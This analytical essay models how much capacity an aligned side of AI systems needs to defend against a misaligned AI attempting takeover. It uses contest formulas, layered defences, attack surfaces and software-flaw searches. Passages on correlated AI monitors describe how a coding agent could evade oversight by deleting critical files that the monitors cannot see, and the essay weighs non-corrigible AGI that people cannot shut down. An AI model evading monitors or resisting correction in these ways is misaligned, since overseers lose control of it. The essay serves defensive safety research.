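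An attacker that is "nine times as effective" as the defender does not necessarily have k = 9. In a version of the contest formula that Jia and colleagues discuss, each side's effort is raised to a power r and then multiplied by an effectiveness weight. If the attacker's weight is nine times the defender's, the defender needs nine times the attacker's effort to match it when r is 1, but only three times when r is 2. Lanchester's laws give the same two ratios. Anyone who estimates the quality of AI attackers therefore has to specify whether the advantage applies before or after effort is raised to the power r.

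Some AI conflicts would roughly follow the square law. Drones fighting over open ground can choose their targets and attack each one in groups. Once aligned systems have located a misaligned one in a data centre, some can cut its network connections while others revoke its passwords or warn the operators.

The linear law is a better match when defenders cannot help each other. If each company's AI guards only that company's network and cannot see or enter the others, an attacker faces the AIs one at a time. The same is true of defenders that each check one stream of messages or transactions. In the example above, letting the defenders combine reduces k from 9 to 3, which is as valuable as tripling the number of defenders. Sharing information and access between organisations could therefore help the aligned side a lot without any additional AI.

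Neither law describes every kind of attack. Both assume that a disabled unit stays disabled, but an AI system can restart from a backup. They also assume that the defenders win by destroying the attackers, but once someone has released a pathogen, destroying the AI that designed it doesn't stop the outbreak. For such an attack, k has to be based on the cost of vaccines, protective equipment and detection compared with the cost of making the pathogen.

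### The three-to-one rule

Military planners have long used a rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to break through a prepared position. In the terms used here, k is 1/3. The rule became controversial late in the Cold War, when analysts used it to judge whether NATO could stop a Soviet-led invasion of Western Europe. In 1989 the political scientist John Mearsheimer defended it as a guide to what happens at the point of attack. Joshua Epstein objected that attackers had often won with a smaller advantage.

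A defender's safety depends heavily on how large an advantage attackers need. Van Evera considers two states whose force ratio shifts from 2 to 1 in favour of one to 2 to 1 in favour of the other. If attackers need a 3 to 1 advantage, neither state can conquer the other before or after the shift. If they need only 1.5 to 1, the state that was safe before the shift can be conquered after it.

Mearsheimer's point about location matters even more for AI. Suppose a defender spreads 100 units evenly over ten sectors, and an attacker sends 30 units to one of them. The attacker then has the 3 to 1 advantage it needs there, even though the defender has more than three times as many units overall. So k is 1/3 at the point of attack but 3.3 for the conflict as a whole. If a defender has to guard everything and can't move its forces in time, an estimate of k for a single engagement can be ten times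 too low.

### How much of the aligned side can fight

All these calculations treat the whole of D as available for defence. If only a usable fraction u can take part, the defender fights with uD, and the required ratio becomes

R = (k/u) × (h/(1 − h))^(1/r)

If the attacker also has other work to do, the formula should also multiply R by the fraction of its capacity that it can use to attack. In the earlier example of LeCun's duel, the malevolent AI had only 60% of its capacity left to fight with, so R would be multiplied by 0.6.

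Otto and SammyDMartin describe how the law could limit u. They compare five forms that a defensive AI could take, each modelled on an existing kind of organisation. An AI run by a private security company could protect its clients' systems but would have few legal options on anyone else's. An AI police force would have wider powers, but only within one country and only after the misaligned AI had broken a law. An AI army could act abroad, at the risk of starting a war, but usually could not act against its own country's citizens or their AIs. An AI security service could work in secret, but might also cause an international crisis if somebody found out. An AI that took over the functions of a state would have the most freedom to act, but it is unclear whether people would accept it.

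The attitude of a misaligned AI's owner also matters. An owner who realises that the AI is out of control can give permission to stop it. But some owners may not believe that their AI is dangerous, and a few may want it to take over because they think it would run the world better. Otto and SammyDMartin think perhaps only an official police AI could intervene without the owner's consent, and only against an AI that is breaking the law. If an AI could gain power without breaking any law, the usable fraction would be close to zero until it was too late, and no realistic lead in capacity would make up for that.

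Governments could pass laws that give defensive AI more freedom, or take control of it. Otto and SammyDMartin warn that looser rules could themselves be a threat and would be hard to pass while the public doesn't take the danger seriously. They also expect a public backlash against any defensive AI that broke the law, and expect it to be stronger for more powerful AI.

Byrnes adds that responsible people may be reluctant to use their AI aggressively even where they could. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. He considers extreme alternatives, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would keep A at zero. Another is to rely on friendly AGIs that are not "corrigible", meaning they don't let people correct them or shut them down. A defender that needs nobody's permission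 would have a u close to one. But if its makers were wrong to think it friendly, its capacity would move from the aligned side to the misaligned side and nobody could switch it off. If the aligned side has 90% of all capacity and a system with 20% turns out to be misaligned, the ratio falls from 9 to 2.3.

Alignment may also weaken the defence directly, because aligned systems spend some of their computing power on safety checks or wait for human approval. Neither Byrnes nor Otto and SammyDMartin estimate by how much. If the checks use a fifth of the aligned side's capacity, R rises by a quarter, which is small compared with the effect of r. The effect would matter much more if alignment made systems less intelligent, since extra copies may not make up for a lack of ability, or if waiting for approval made them too slow to respond.

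These limits multiply. Suppose the aligned side can take half of its capacity off other work, has legal authority and the owners' permission to use half of that, and loses a fifth of what remains to safety checks. The usable fraction is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.2, and every required ratio is five times as large. With k = 3, the aligned side needs a ratio of 15 (a share of 93.8%) for an even chance of holding. For a 90% chance, it needs a ratio of 135 if r is 1 and 31 if r is 3, compared with 27 and 6.2 if it could use all of its capacity.

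The aligned side largely controls the usable fraction, unlike k and r. Governments could agree in advance which systems may act in an emergency, on whose authority, and on whose computers. In the example, doubling the share of capacity that is legally permitted to act would halve the required ratio. To get the same benefit by building more AI, the aligned side would have to double its total capacity while the misaligned side didn't grow.

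### Whether a single balance exists

An essay on the blog The Course Correct argues that the most important misconception about the offense-defense balance is that a single balance exists. The cost of attack relative to defence depends on who is attacking whom and what they want. In the essay's example of three imaginary countries, Countryland is flat, Nationplace is mountainous and has built its army for attack, and Stateground has long, exposed coasts. The table gives the essay's four cost ratios with the matching values of k. The last column, added here as an illustration, gives the R needed to hold with 90% probability if r is 1 and the cost ratio marks an even contest.

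| Attack | Cost of attack to cost of defence | k | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countryland takes half of Nationplace | 3:1 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Countryland takes all of Nationplace | 1:1 | 1 | 9 |
| Countryland invades Stateground | 1:2 | 2 | 18 |
| Nationplace takes half of Countryland | 1:6 | 6 | 54 |

The required ratio varies by a factor of 18 among three neighbours using the same technology. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree that it is sometimes better to speak of "an" offense-defense balance for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. So a general statement such as "AI favours the attacker" isn't specific enough to determine k.

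The formula still works for one clearly stated goal, such as stopping a misaligned AI from shutting down a country's power grid for a week, given the grid's present defences. Researchers can estimate k for that goal from the costs of real attacks and defences, as some have begun to do for hacking. The estimate would not apply to a different target, or to the same grid after its operators had replaced their software.

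It would not apply to a counterattack either, because when the aligned side tries to shut down a misaligned AI, as LeCun's machine does, the aligned side is the attacker and the misaligned AI's defences determine the cost. The Course Correct multiplies the two cost ratios to determine whether a pair of rivals has more to gain from attacking or defending. For Countryland and Nationplace, 3:1 times 1:6 gives 1:2, so both have more to gain from attacking, even though Countryland's own attack cost is high. An aligned side in this position might do best to strike first, but it would need to know where the misaligned AI was.

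Defending against one threat can also change the balance for another. In the essay, Countryland builds impenetrable walls along its borders, which makes an invasion by Nationplace much harder. But Stateground has a secret stock of biological weapons that it has never used, for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people, and the walls remove that fear. A defender's own improvements can therefore make an estimate of k out of date.

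Differences in the offence-defence balance between domains matter most when the goal is to prevent takeover, because a misaligned AI can choose among several routes. Otto and SammyDMartin estimate that attack currently has a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in cybersecurity. They think the balance in physical defence depends on the context, and they are unsure about large-scale persuasion but lean towards attack. They call these assessments speculative. Under their "single domain theorem", the whole defence fails if an attacker can win in one domain and winning there is enough for a takeover.

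The required ratio can't be based on an average across domains, because an attacker can choose the domain where the defence is weakest. The Course Correct suggests a geometric mean as one way to combine the balances of different conflicts, but calls the right method an open question. Suppose the aligned side has 30 times the misaligned side's capacity and can use all of it in any domain, that r is 1, and that k is 1/3 for ground combat, 3 for hacking and 30 for biology. The geometric mean of k is about 3.1, which would give the defence a 91% chance of holding. But an attacker that knows these figures will choose biology, where the defence has a 50% chance.

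## Many targets, many attempts and layers of defence

An attacker that can choose its domain can also choose its target, and can keep trying after it fails. *Five Lies and a Truth*, a security presentation, quotes an old saying: "Attackers only have to be right once; defenders have to be right every time." If that were literally true, even a very large aligned majority would eventually lose, since no defence works every time. The saying's accuracy depends on how much harder each extra target or attempt makes the defender's job.

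### The cost of guarding every target

Suppose a country has m equally vital targets, such as power grids and water systems, and losing any one would be a disaster. The misaligned side has A units and can send them all to one target without the defender knowing which. With an attack advantage of k, each target needs kA units for an even chance of stopping the attack, so the country needs mkA in total and R is mk. In the earlier example of a defender who spread 100 units over ten sectors, m was 10 and k was 1/3. With 100 targets and the same k, R is 33, which is an aligned share of 97%. If k is 3, R is 300 and the share is 99.7%.

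Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, model a game in which both sides choose their forces strategically. Whichever side commits more force to a target wins it, and the attacker needs to win only one. They prove that the attacker hits at most one target, chosen at random. When the stakes are such that the attacker always attacks and each side wins half the time, their formulas imply that a defender with n targets commits n times as much force as the attacker on average, which is the same multiplier with k = 1.

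In the model's equilibrium, a defender with five times as much at stake as the attacker spends no more than it would if their stakes were equal. The attacker attacks only one time in five, so the defender's chance of losing falls from 50% to 10%. This protection depends on the attacker caring about the resources it would use up. A misaligned AI that expects its developers to shut it down anyway may have little reason to hold back.

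When luck affects the outcome, the attacker's best plan depends on the decisiveness, r. If the defender spreads its forces evenly over ten targets and r is 1, the attacker does best to spread its forces too, because ten small chances add up to more than one larger chance. R for an even chance is then 13.9k instead of 10k. If r is 2, the attacker does better to concentrate on one target, and R is 10k. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, find that a defender who must win on every front gains nothing from the contest once there are enough fronts, even with an advantage on each. Sometimes the defender surrenders without a fight. Their result concerns whether defending is worth the resources it takes, so it is less discouraging when the alternative is extinction.

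### What removes the multiplier

The multiplier falls if the attacker must take several targets to succeed. If it must take j of the m targets, it can send only A/j units to each, so R falls from mk to mk/j. If a blackout requires five of ten substations to fail, R is 2k instead of 10k.

Secrecy further reduces the resources a defender needs. When any one of n backups can keep a service running, the attacker has to hit all n, while the defender can secretly pick one to guard. Kovenock and Roberson therefore count the whole set as 1/n of a target. In one of their examples, six single points of failure and two sets of five backups make 16 targets, with a weighted total of 6.4. Adding a spare for each of the six would raise the number of targets to 22 but lower the weighted total to 3.4.

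The multiplier therefore depends on the goal of the defence. Preventing all serious harm means protecting every hospital, bank and power grid, so m is very large. A takeover would probably require many governments and armed forces to fail at about the same time, so the attacker would have to win everywhere. A contagious pathogen is an exception, because it needs to escape in only one place.

In software, copying a fix can remove most of the multiplier. If a thousand companies run the same program, its developer can fix a flaw once and send the patch to all of them. The companies still have to install it, and those that wait are exposed to an exploit that attackers can copy just as easily.

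The number of flaws also matters less than one might expect. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a defender that tests an AI system in rounds and repairs every flaw it finds. If each remaining flaw has at least a 1% chance of being found in each round, about 1,150 rounds are enough to fix 1,000 flaws with 99% probability, and about 1,840 are enough to fix a million. This bound assumes that every repair works and that no later update undoes it, which is a strong assumption for AI systems because further training can weaken earlier safeguards. The bound also leaves out the cost of each round, and the defender may need to do far more testing per round to keep a 1% chance of finding each of a million flaws. If the system keeps gaining new abilities that bring new flaws, some flaws may always remain open, even though each one is eventually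 fixed.

When defenders can move between targets, detection matters more than the number of targets. Suppose an attacker has 10 units, k is 3 and there are 100 targets. Guarding each target separately takes 3,000 units. If two units at each target can delay the attack until a reserve of 30 arrives, 230 units are enough, and R falls from 300 to 23. Aligned AI could in principle move between computer networks in seconds, but only if their owners have agreed to let it in.

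To stay undetected, an intruder has to succeed every time. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, points out that a defender needs to notice only one sign of an intruder to begin responding, and that an intruder who spreads to more systems is more likely to leave one. In its slides, the security company Splunk (2022) makes the same argument about the successive phases of an attack. If an attack takes 20 steps and each has an independent 10% chance of giving the intruder away, the intruder gets through unnoticed only 12% of the time. But detection helps the defender only if it happens while the damage can still be prevented.

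### Many attempts against many layers

AI could also make it cheap to attack the same target over and over. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models a "blockade", in which an attacker has to get past every one of several layers of defence, such as passwords, firewalls and restricted permissions. Each of the n layers fails with probability p, and the attackers make N attempts. If all failures are independent, the chance of a breach follows in three steps:

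1. A single attempt gets through all the layers with probability p^n.
2. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p^n)^N.
3. At least one attempt succeeds with probability L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N.

In Lohn's example, each layer fails 43% of the time. Ten such layers let through about one attempt in 4,600, so the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is about 0.001. For N attempts against n layers that each fail with probability p, the chance L that at least one gets through is about N × p^n when L is small, so the defence needs about ln(N/L)/ln(1/p) layers. The table applies this formula to larger numbers of attempts.

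| Independent attempts | Layers needed for a breach chance of about 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 17 |
| 1 million | 25 |
| 1 billion | 33 |
| 1 trillion | 41 |

Going from five attempts to a million multiplies the attacker's work by 200,000, but it multiplies the number of layers the defender needs by only 2.5, from ten to 25. The defender could also keep ten layers and improve them until each fails 13% of the time. So the saying is misleading about repeated attacks on one target, because although the attacker needs only one successful attempt, that attempt has to get past all 25 layers.

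This is good news for the aligned side, but Lohn notes that layers cost money, slow down work and annoy users, and that some systems, such as a public web service, may have few of them. The blockade formula also assumes that attackers learn nothing from failed attempts, though Lohn relaxes this assumption in a separate model.

Layers don't remove the many-targets multiplier either. Suppose a thousand companies each face a million attempts, and the goal is to keep the chance of any breach to 0.001. That is a billion attempts in total, so each company needs 33 layers and together they need 33,000. The cost is bearable if the layers are software that companies can copy, but it may not be if they are human inspectors.

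The attempts may also be less independent than the formula assumes. Lohn observes that today's large-scale attacks, such as worms, repeat one technique, so the attempts against a given target usually all fail or all succeed. AI could make each attempt original, but a million copies of one misaligned system might still have many of the same ideas, and their attempts would then amount to far fewer than a million independent ones.

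### When every layer has the same flaw

The more dangerous assumption is that the layers are independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that everyone recommends layers without saying how much protection each one adds, and that multiplying their failure rates is valid only if the layers fail independently.

A defence can still work if its layers are mildly dependent, but it needs more of them. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) models this dependence by making each further layer f times as likely to fail as it would be if the layers were independent. If f is 1.5 and p is still 0.43, the defence needs 19 layers instead of ten against five attempts, and 47 instead of 25 against a million. The number of layers still grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Lohn also found that similarity among attackers helps the defender more than similarity among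 defences hurts the defender.

A flaw that opens every layer at once is much worse. If the attacker finds and uses such a flaw with probability q, the chance of a breach becomes

L = q + (1 − q) × [1 − (1 − p^n)^N]

The chance of a breach can never be less than q. With q at 1%, 25 layers facing a million attempts have a 1.07% chance of a breach, and a hundred layers still have a 1% chance. So if all the extra capacity goes into more layers of the same kind, no ratio of aligned to misaligned capacity can make the defence hold with 99.9% probability. More attempts can also raise q by giving the attacker more chances to find the flaw. Against a very persistent attacker, q approaches the probability that a usable flaw exists.

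Defenders built on the same AI model are likely to have this problem. The same trick fools every copy, even though all of them remain aligned. In the earlier example, by contrast, one training failure could make a developer's whole capacity misaligned. A misaligned AI built on the same model as the defenders could test tricks on itself before using them.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, show how little such copies add as monitors. They consider N monitors that each give a noisy reading of what an AI agent is doing. If any two monitors' errors have correlation c, averaging all the readings leaves a fraction c + (1 − c)/N of a single monitor's error variance. With c = 0.3, ten monitors are as accurate as 2.7 independent ones, a hundred are as accurate as 3.3, and no larger number is more accurate than 3.4. With c = 0.9, a million monitors are as accurate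 as 1.1 independent ones.

In that calculation the monitors eventually catch the agent because each new reading adds some evidence, but they never catch it if it misbehaves in a way that none of them can observe. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of monitors that count a coding agent's destructive operations but don't record their targets. The agent can switch from deleting scratch files to deleting the main version of a program without changing the count. More monitors of the same kind would not help, but one that checked the targets would.

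Nagaraj and Lee's results are mathematical, and they chose their parameter values for illustration. Some experimental support comes from Zanolini (2026), who found in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that attacks could fool AI monitors at the same time when the monitors relied on the same source of evidence.

Failures can also spread from one defender to another. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of contagion, a compromised AI agent compromises β others on average. If β is below 1, the outbreak stays small however many agents there are. If β is 2, it can reach 80% of them. Dividing the agents into ten isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts in one place to 8% of the total, but an attacker that can get into all ten groups separately still reaches 80%. Isolation therefore works better against accidents than against a capable adversary. It also makes it harder for the groups to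 reinforce each other.

Using different models across layers can make a breach much less likely. Suppose half the layers use one model and half use another, and each model has an independent 1% chance of a flaw that opens all its layers. The chance that both halves open is then 0.01%. If each half has enough layers to hold without the other, the minimum chance of a breach is 100 times lower than with a single model. Developers train real models on similar data with similar methods, so their flaws are unlikely to be fully independent and the actual gain would be smaller.

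Diversity also makes it harder to protect many targets by copying one defence. A patch can protect a thousand companies because they all run the same program, and for the same reason one undiscovered flaw exposes them all. Identical defenders recover quickly from attacks that leave time for a repair, but they are a poor choice against an attack that does irreversible damage the first time.

### How shared signals offset extra attack surfaces

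Organisations have many attack surfaces, which are separate routes an attacker might use to get in, such as email, cloud accounts and office networks. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models how the number of surfaces affects an arms race in which both sides invest in AI. The chance of a breach on each surface follows a contest success function. The paper derives from this an "arms race ratio", which is the increase in breach risk from a little more attacking AI divided by the decrease from a little more defensive AI. A ratio above 1 means that the next unit of investment does more for the attacker. This ratio is different from R, which measures how many times larger the aligned side must be.

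At the start of the arms race, having m surfaces multiplies the ratio for a single surface by

m^ρ / (1 + γ(m − 1))

ρ measures how thinly the defender has to spread its attention. It is 1 if a team of fixed size divides its time equally among the surfaces, and 0 if the capacity to process warnings grows in proportion to the number of surfaces. γ measures how much a warning on one surface helps detection on another. It is 0 if the warning doesn't help, and 1 if it helps as much as a warning on that other surface would. The table gives the arms race ratio when ρ is 1, using an illustrative ratio of 0.5 for one surface.

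| Attack surfaces | γ = 0 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Without sharing, a defender with the advantage on one surface is at a severe disadvantage on a hundred. With γ at 0.5, it keeps a slight advantage no matter how many surfaces it has, because the multiplier cannot exceed 1/γ. When ρ is 1, the same formula gives the number of independent monitors that N correlated monitors are equivalent to. Sharing limits what the attacker gains from more surfaces in the same way that correlation limits what the defender gains from more monitors.

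Bono writes that full sharing "completely neutralizes" the attacker's advantage from extra surfaces. That is true of the arms race ratio when ρ is 1, but the chance of a breach still rises because the attacker has more places to try, even though sharing stops each surface from becoming weaker as others are added. If each surface has an independent 1% chance of a breach, an organisation with ten surfaces has a 9.6% chance of at least one breach, and one with a hundred has a 63% chance. To keep the total at 1% with a hundred surfaces, the defender has to reduce the chance on each one to about 0.01%.

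The "adversarial discount" of the title is the defensive effectiveness lost as the attacker's AI adapts. An attacker facing a good detector, for example, will invest in evading it. The more the defender has invested, the more the attacker gains from undermining that investment, so the arms race ratio gets worse for the defender as its own spending rises. A ratio that starts at 0.5 may therefore not stay there. A defender can look for weaknesses by attacking its own systems with AI, but Bono expects this to reduce the discount without eliminating it, because defenders, unlike attackers, have to repair each flaw without disrupting the service.

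Sharing signals may also change how attackers behave. A complex attack across many surfaces leaves traces on all of them, so if a defender can connect those traces, a simple attack on one surface can become the attacker's better choice. Bono cautions that an attacker with much to gain will switch to simpler methods rather than give up, and a misaligned AI attempting a takeover would presumably be such an attacker. Sharing also does little to stop an initial compromise through a supplier's software, though it can help detect what the attacker does afterwards.

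The most valuable signals may come from other organisations, since some campaigns are visible only to someone who can see many victims at once. Bono argues that organisations will share too little information, because each bears the full burden of contributing but receives only part of the benefit. They may also spend too much on private defences that only divert the attacker to a neighbour. If so, total spending on defence overstates how well protected the aligned side is as a whole. This part of the argument is economic reasoning, not a theorem, because the formal model has only one defender.

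## How the required ratio changes as both sides grow

The ratio form of the contest formula, which gave most of the required ratios so far, depends only on the ratio between the two sides and not on their size. Under this formula, if 27 units of defence hold against one unit of attack, 27 million hold against one million. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that size often does affect the outcome, which matters because both sides will probably have far more AI in a few years than they have now. In their models of ground invasion and hacking, growth on both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. A ratio that is safe today may therefore be too small after some growth and larger than necessary after a lot more.

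### Holding a border

The invasion model works as follows:

1. A border has N points where the attacker might strike. The defender doesn't know which it will choose, so it spreads its D units evenly, with D/N at each point.
2. At most M units can fight at one point, because more would get in each other's way.
3. The attacker fills as many points as it can up to that limit.
4. Each defending unit offsets B attacking units, so M − B × D/N attackers break through at each point they fill, or none if that number is negative.

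The table uses ten points and a B of 2, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's graphs, and an assumed limit of 100 units at each point.

| Units on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 80 |
| 200 | 20 | 120 |
| 300 | 30 | 120 |
| 400 | 40 | 80 |
| 500 or more | 50 or more | 0 |

An attacker with 200 units, for example, fills two points with 100 units each and meets 20 defenders at each. The defenders at each point offset 40 attackers, so the other 60 break through.

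To stop any attacker with at least 100 units, the defender needs 50 units at each of the ten targets, or 500 in total. The required ratio, R, is therefore 5 if the attacker has 100 units, 1 if it has 500 and 0.5 if it has 1,000. The 5 is again the many-targets multiplier, which is ten targets times an attack advantage of 1/2. The ratio falls as the attacker grows beyond 100 units because it can't use more than 100 at one target.

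Garfinkel and Dafoe use the Maginot Line as a historical example of a thin defence. France did not extend these fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources.

This result depends on the limit on crowding. If any number of attackers could fight at one point, R would stay at 5 however large the two sides became. Beaches and roads impose a limit, and the Allies suffered from congestion when they landed in Normandy. It is less clear what would stop a million copies of an AI from working on the same computer network. The model also has only one round, so the attacker can't send a second wave. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that more rounds would not change the pattern, but they haven't explored this in depth.

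### Searching for software flaws

The second model covers zero-days, software flaws unknown to developers and users. A program has N flaws. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each at random, and the defenders fix every flaw they find. On average, this leaves attackers with A × (1 − D/N) usable flaws. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, attackers keep 9. They keep 25 if each side finds 50, and 9 again if each side finds 90. Once defenders find all 100, attackers have none left.

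This version assumes that searchers never waste time on a flaw they have already found. The following illustration drops that assumption. Attackers put in search effort a and defenders put in b, where one unit of effort finds each flaw once on average, though some flaws turn up several times and others not at all. Attackers then find a given flaw with probability 1 − e^(−a), and defenders miss it with probability e^(−b). Out of 100 flaws, the number that only attackers find is, on average,

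100 × (1 − e^(−a)) × e^(−b)

Suppose the defence has to keep this number below 0.01, which means attackers have at most a 1% chance of holding any usable flaw. Solving for b gives b = ln(10,000 × (1 − e^(−a))), and R = b/a.

| Attackers' effort (a) | Flaws only attackers find, equal effort | Same, defenders search 9 times as much | R for fewer than 0.01 flaws | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
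| 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 460 | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 3.9 | 69 | 98.6% |
| 1 | 23 | 0.008 | 8.8 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.005 | almost 0 | 0.9 | 48% |

R falls so quickly because the defenders need a nearly fixed amount of searching to clean out the program. As a rises from 0.1 to 10, the required b rises only from 6.9 to 9.2. That amount is much larger than a weak attacker's effort but small compared with a strong attacker's.

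The middle column shows the danger of moderate growth. At the lowest level of effort, a defender with a 9 to 1 lead leaves attackers about 0.9 flaws. If both sides grow tenfold, the lead is the same but attackers have 3.9 flaws. If both grow tenfold again, attackers have almost none.

The two sides' searches may also overlap more than this formula assumes. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools might find the same flaws more often than humans do, which would help the defender. In the extreme case where everyone's AI finds flaws in the same order, a defender who searches as hard as the attackers has already found everything they find, and R is about 1 at every level. Building defenders on the same AI model as the attackers would therefore be an advantage here, although it is bad when it gives every layer of a defence the same blind spot.

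### When growth keeps helping the attacker

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four properties that together produce their pattern. A fully defended point must be safe, and the defender must be able to fully defend every point by investing enough. At some lower level of investment, the attacker must be able to find a gap. The attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point and achieve something if it succeeds at any point.

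Missile defence probably lacks the second property. Suppose A missiles face D interceptors, each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and each missile that gets through hits with probability Q. The expected number of hits is then Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A). At a fixed ratio of interceptors to missiles, doubling the number of missiles doubles the expected hits. If P is one half and Q is 1, limiting the attack to one expected hit takes 3 interceptors per missile against 8 missiles, 6.3 against 80, and 9.6 against 800. So R rises slowly as both sides grow. Enough interceptors to form a solid wall would change this, but they would probably interfere with each other before reaching that density.

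A defensive drone swarm can hover in one place, coordinate its movements and take on several attackers in turn, so it might be able to fill the air around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible but far from certain that large swarms will eventually favour defence.

### Plugging holes, watching them and spotting forgeries

In the software model, the defender permanently fixes every hole it finds, but many weaknesses can't be permanently fixed. For example, a utility may know that vandals could cut a remote power line but only be able to monitor it.

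Suppose there are 100 such weak points and the defender can watch 20 at once. If each side has found 20 at random, the defender can watch all of its 20, and on average 16 of the attacker's 20 are unwatched. If each side has found all 100, the attacker can choose from 80 unwatched points, so better searching by both sides has helped only the attacker. More AI might still help the defender if it could do the watching as well as the searching, since a defender who can watch all 100 points is nearly as safe as one who has plugged them.

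Other contests depend on telling good items from bad ones. Cunningham (2023), in *The Influence of AI on Content Moderation and Communication*, distinguishes two kinds of property a defender might check. An internal property depends only on the content, such as whether a picture contains nudity. An external property depends on some fact outside the content, such as whether a photograph is genuine or who really sent a message.

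Better AI helps the defender detect internal properties, even if the attacker has the same classifier. The attacker can keep altering a forbidden post until the classifier misses it, but the post has to remain forbidden, and an accurate classifier misses few forbidden posts. The attacker needs about ten tries if the classifier misses one version in ten, and about 10,000 if it misses one in 10,000. Cunningham notes that, by Meta's figures, several kinds of banned content became two to five times less common on its platforms between 2017 and 2022, and credits much of the decline to better classifiers.

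For external properties, the attacker has the advantage instead. A forger with a good model of genuine photographs can adjust a fake until neither a person nor a machine can tell it from a real one. Once the fake is perfect, examining it with more AI doesn't help the defender, so no ratio is large enough. The defender has to check something else, such as where the picture came from. The same applies to an instruction that appears to come from a company's chief executive. Aligned AI may become very good at judging whether the instruction is harmful, but it can't tell who sent it from the text alone.

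### Whether the flaws run out

The falling ratios in the software illustration depend on a limited stock of flaws. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) test this with a formula in which the number of new flaws found each week is C × t^(−α), where t is the number of weeks of searching. The search eventually runs out of new flaws if α is above 1, but keeps finding them if α is below 1. Simple automated testing, which feeds a program random variations of its normal input, had an α between 2 and 4 and found almost nothing new after a few months. People competing for rewards had an α of about 0.4. With the paper's estimate of 6 for C, such a group finds about 97 flaws in the first year and is still finding one every two weeks after ten years.

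If AI searches like those people, defenders will have difficulty finding every flaw. Ten times as much searching finds about four times as many flaws. Lohn and Jackson accept that the number of flaws is finite, but found no evidence that people were near the limit. They warn that more creative search tools could even be counterproductive by constantly supplying new flaws for defenders to manage.

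More recent experience is more encouraging. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, from April 2026, reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla then fixed. An elite human researcher could have found any of them, and Mozilla knows of no kind of flaw that people can find and the model can't. Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will be able to find them all. The defects in any given version of Firefox are surely finite, but it is less certain that defenders will find them all. An earlier Claude model had led to only 22 security fixes, so its search had left many flaws behind, and the later model's search may have too.

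One repair can also remove many flaws. Majumdar and Chavan consider random testing in which each round finds one flaw, possibly one the defender has already fixed. With 1,000 flaws and a separate repair for each, finding and fixing all of them takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the flaws belong to ten equal families and one repair fixes a whole family, the average falls to about 29 rounds. A machine-checked proof that a program has no flaws of a certain kind removes the need to search for them at all.

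New technology has the opposite effect because it adds to the stock of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe separate the effect of growth from two other effects of technology. Technology can create an entirely new form of conflict, as computers did, or change how an existing one works, and either can undo the defender's progress. Mozilla warns that if AI writes code too complex for people to understand, flaws could multiply at least as fast as AI finds them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites Lohn's similar prediction that AI will leave defenders with more products to protect, and more complex ones, though AI may also help design them with fewer flaws.

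Suppose that in the earlier illustration both sides have put in ten units of effort, so the old program is practically clean. A new program then appears with 100 flaws. Nobody has searched it, so effort on it starts at zero and has to pass through the dangerous middle range. If both sides search at the same speed, the number of usable flaws attackers hold peaks at 25. At one unit of effort a week each, attackers hold at least one usable flaw for about four and a half weeks. At ten units a week, they do so for about three days, but the peak is still 25. Growth on both sides therefore shortens the dangerous period without lowering its peak, and each new release starts another.

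### Whether repairs and investment keep up

Those three days apply only if defenders fix a flaw as soon as they find it. In practice, repair has become the slow step. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme in which the company and about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75, partly because the reports were so recent. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies repairing their own code with another Claude model were faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

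Users then have to install the patch, and speeding that up would help more than writing patches faster. Lohn and Jackson use an estimate that for about half of all flaws, half of the affected systems have the patch after 100 days. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, the companion report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, estimates that if AI could write both exploits and patches instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed after 100 days than without it. Attackers could use their exploits at once, while many users would still be waiting to update.

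Slow repair can reverse the direction in which R changes. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a system in which new flaws keep arriving, defenders find them and queue them for repair, and attackers exploiting a flaw attract others to it. The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the defenders' discovery rate and spare repair capacity both exceed the growth rate of the attacking population. In the paper's example, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25 and spare repair capacity is 0.20, and each flaw is exploited 34 times on average.

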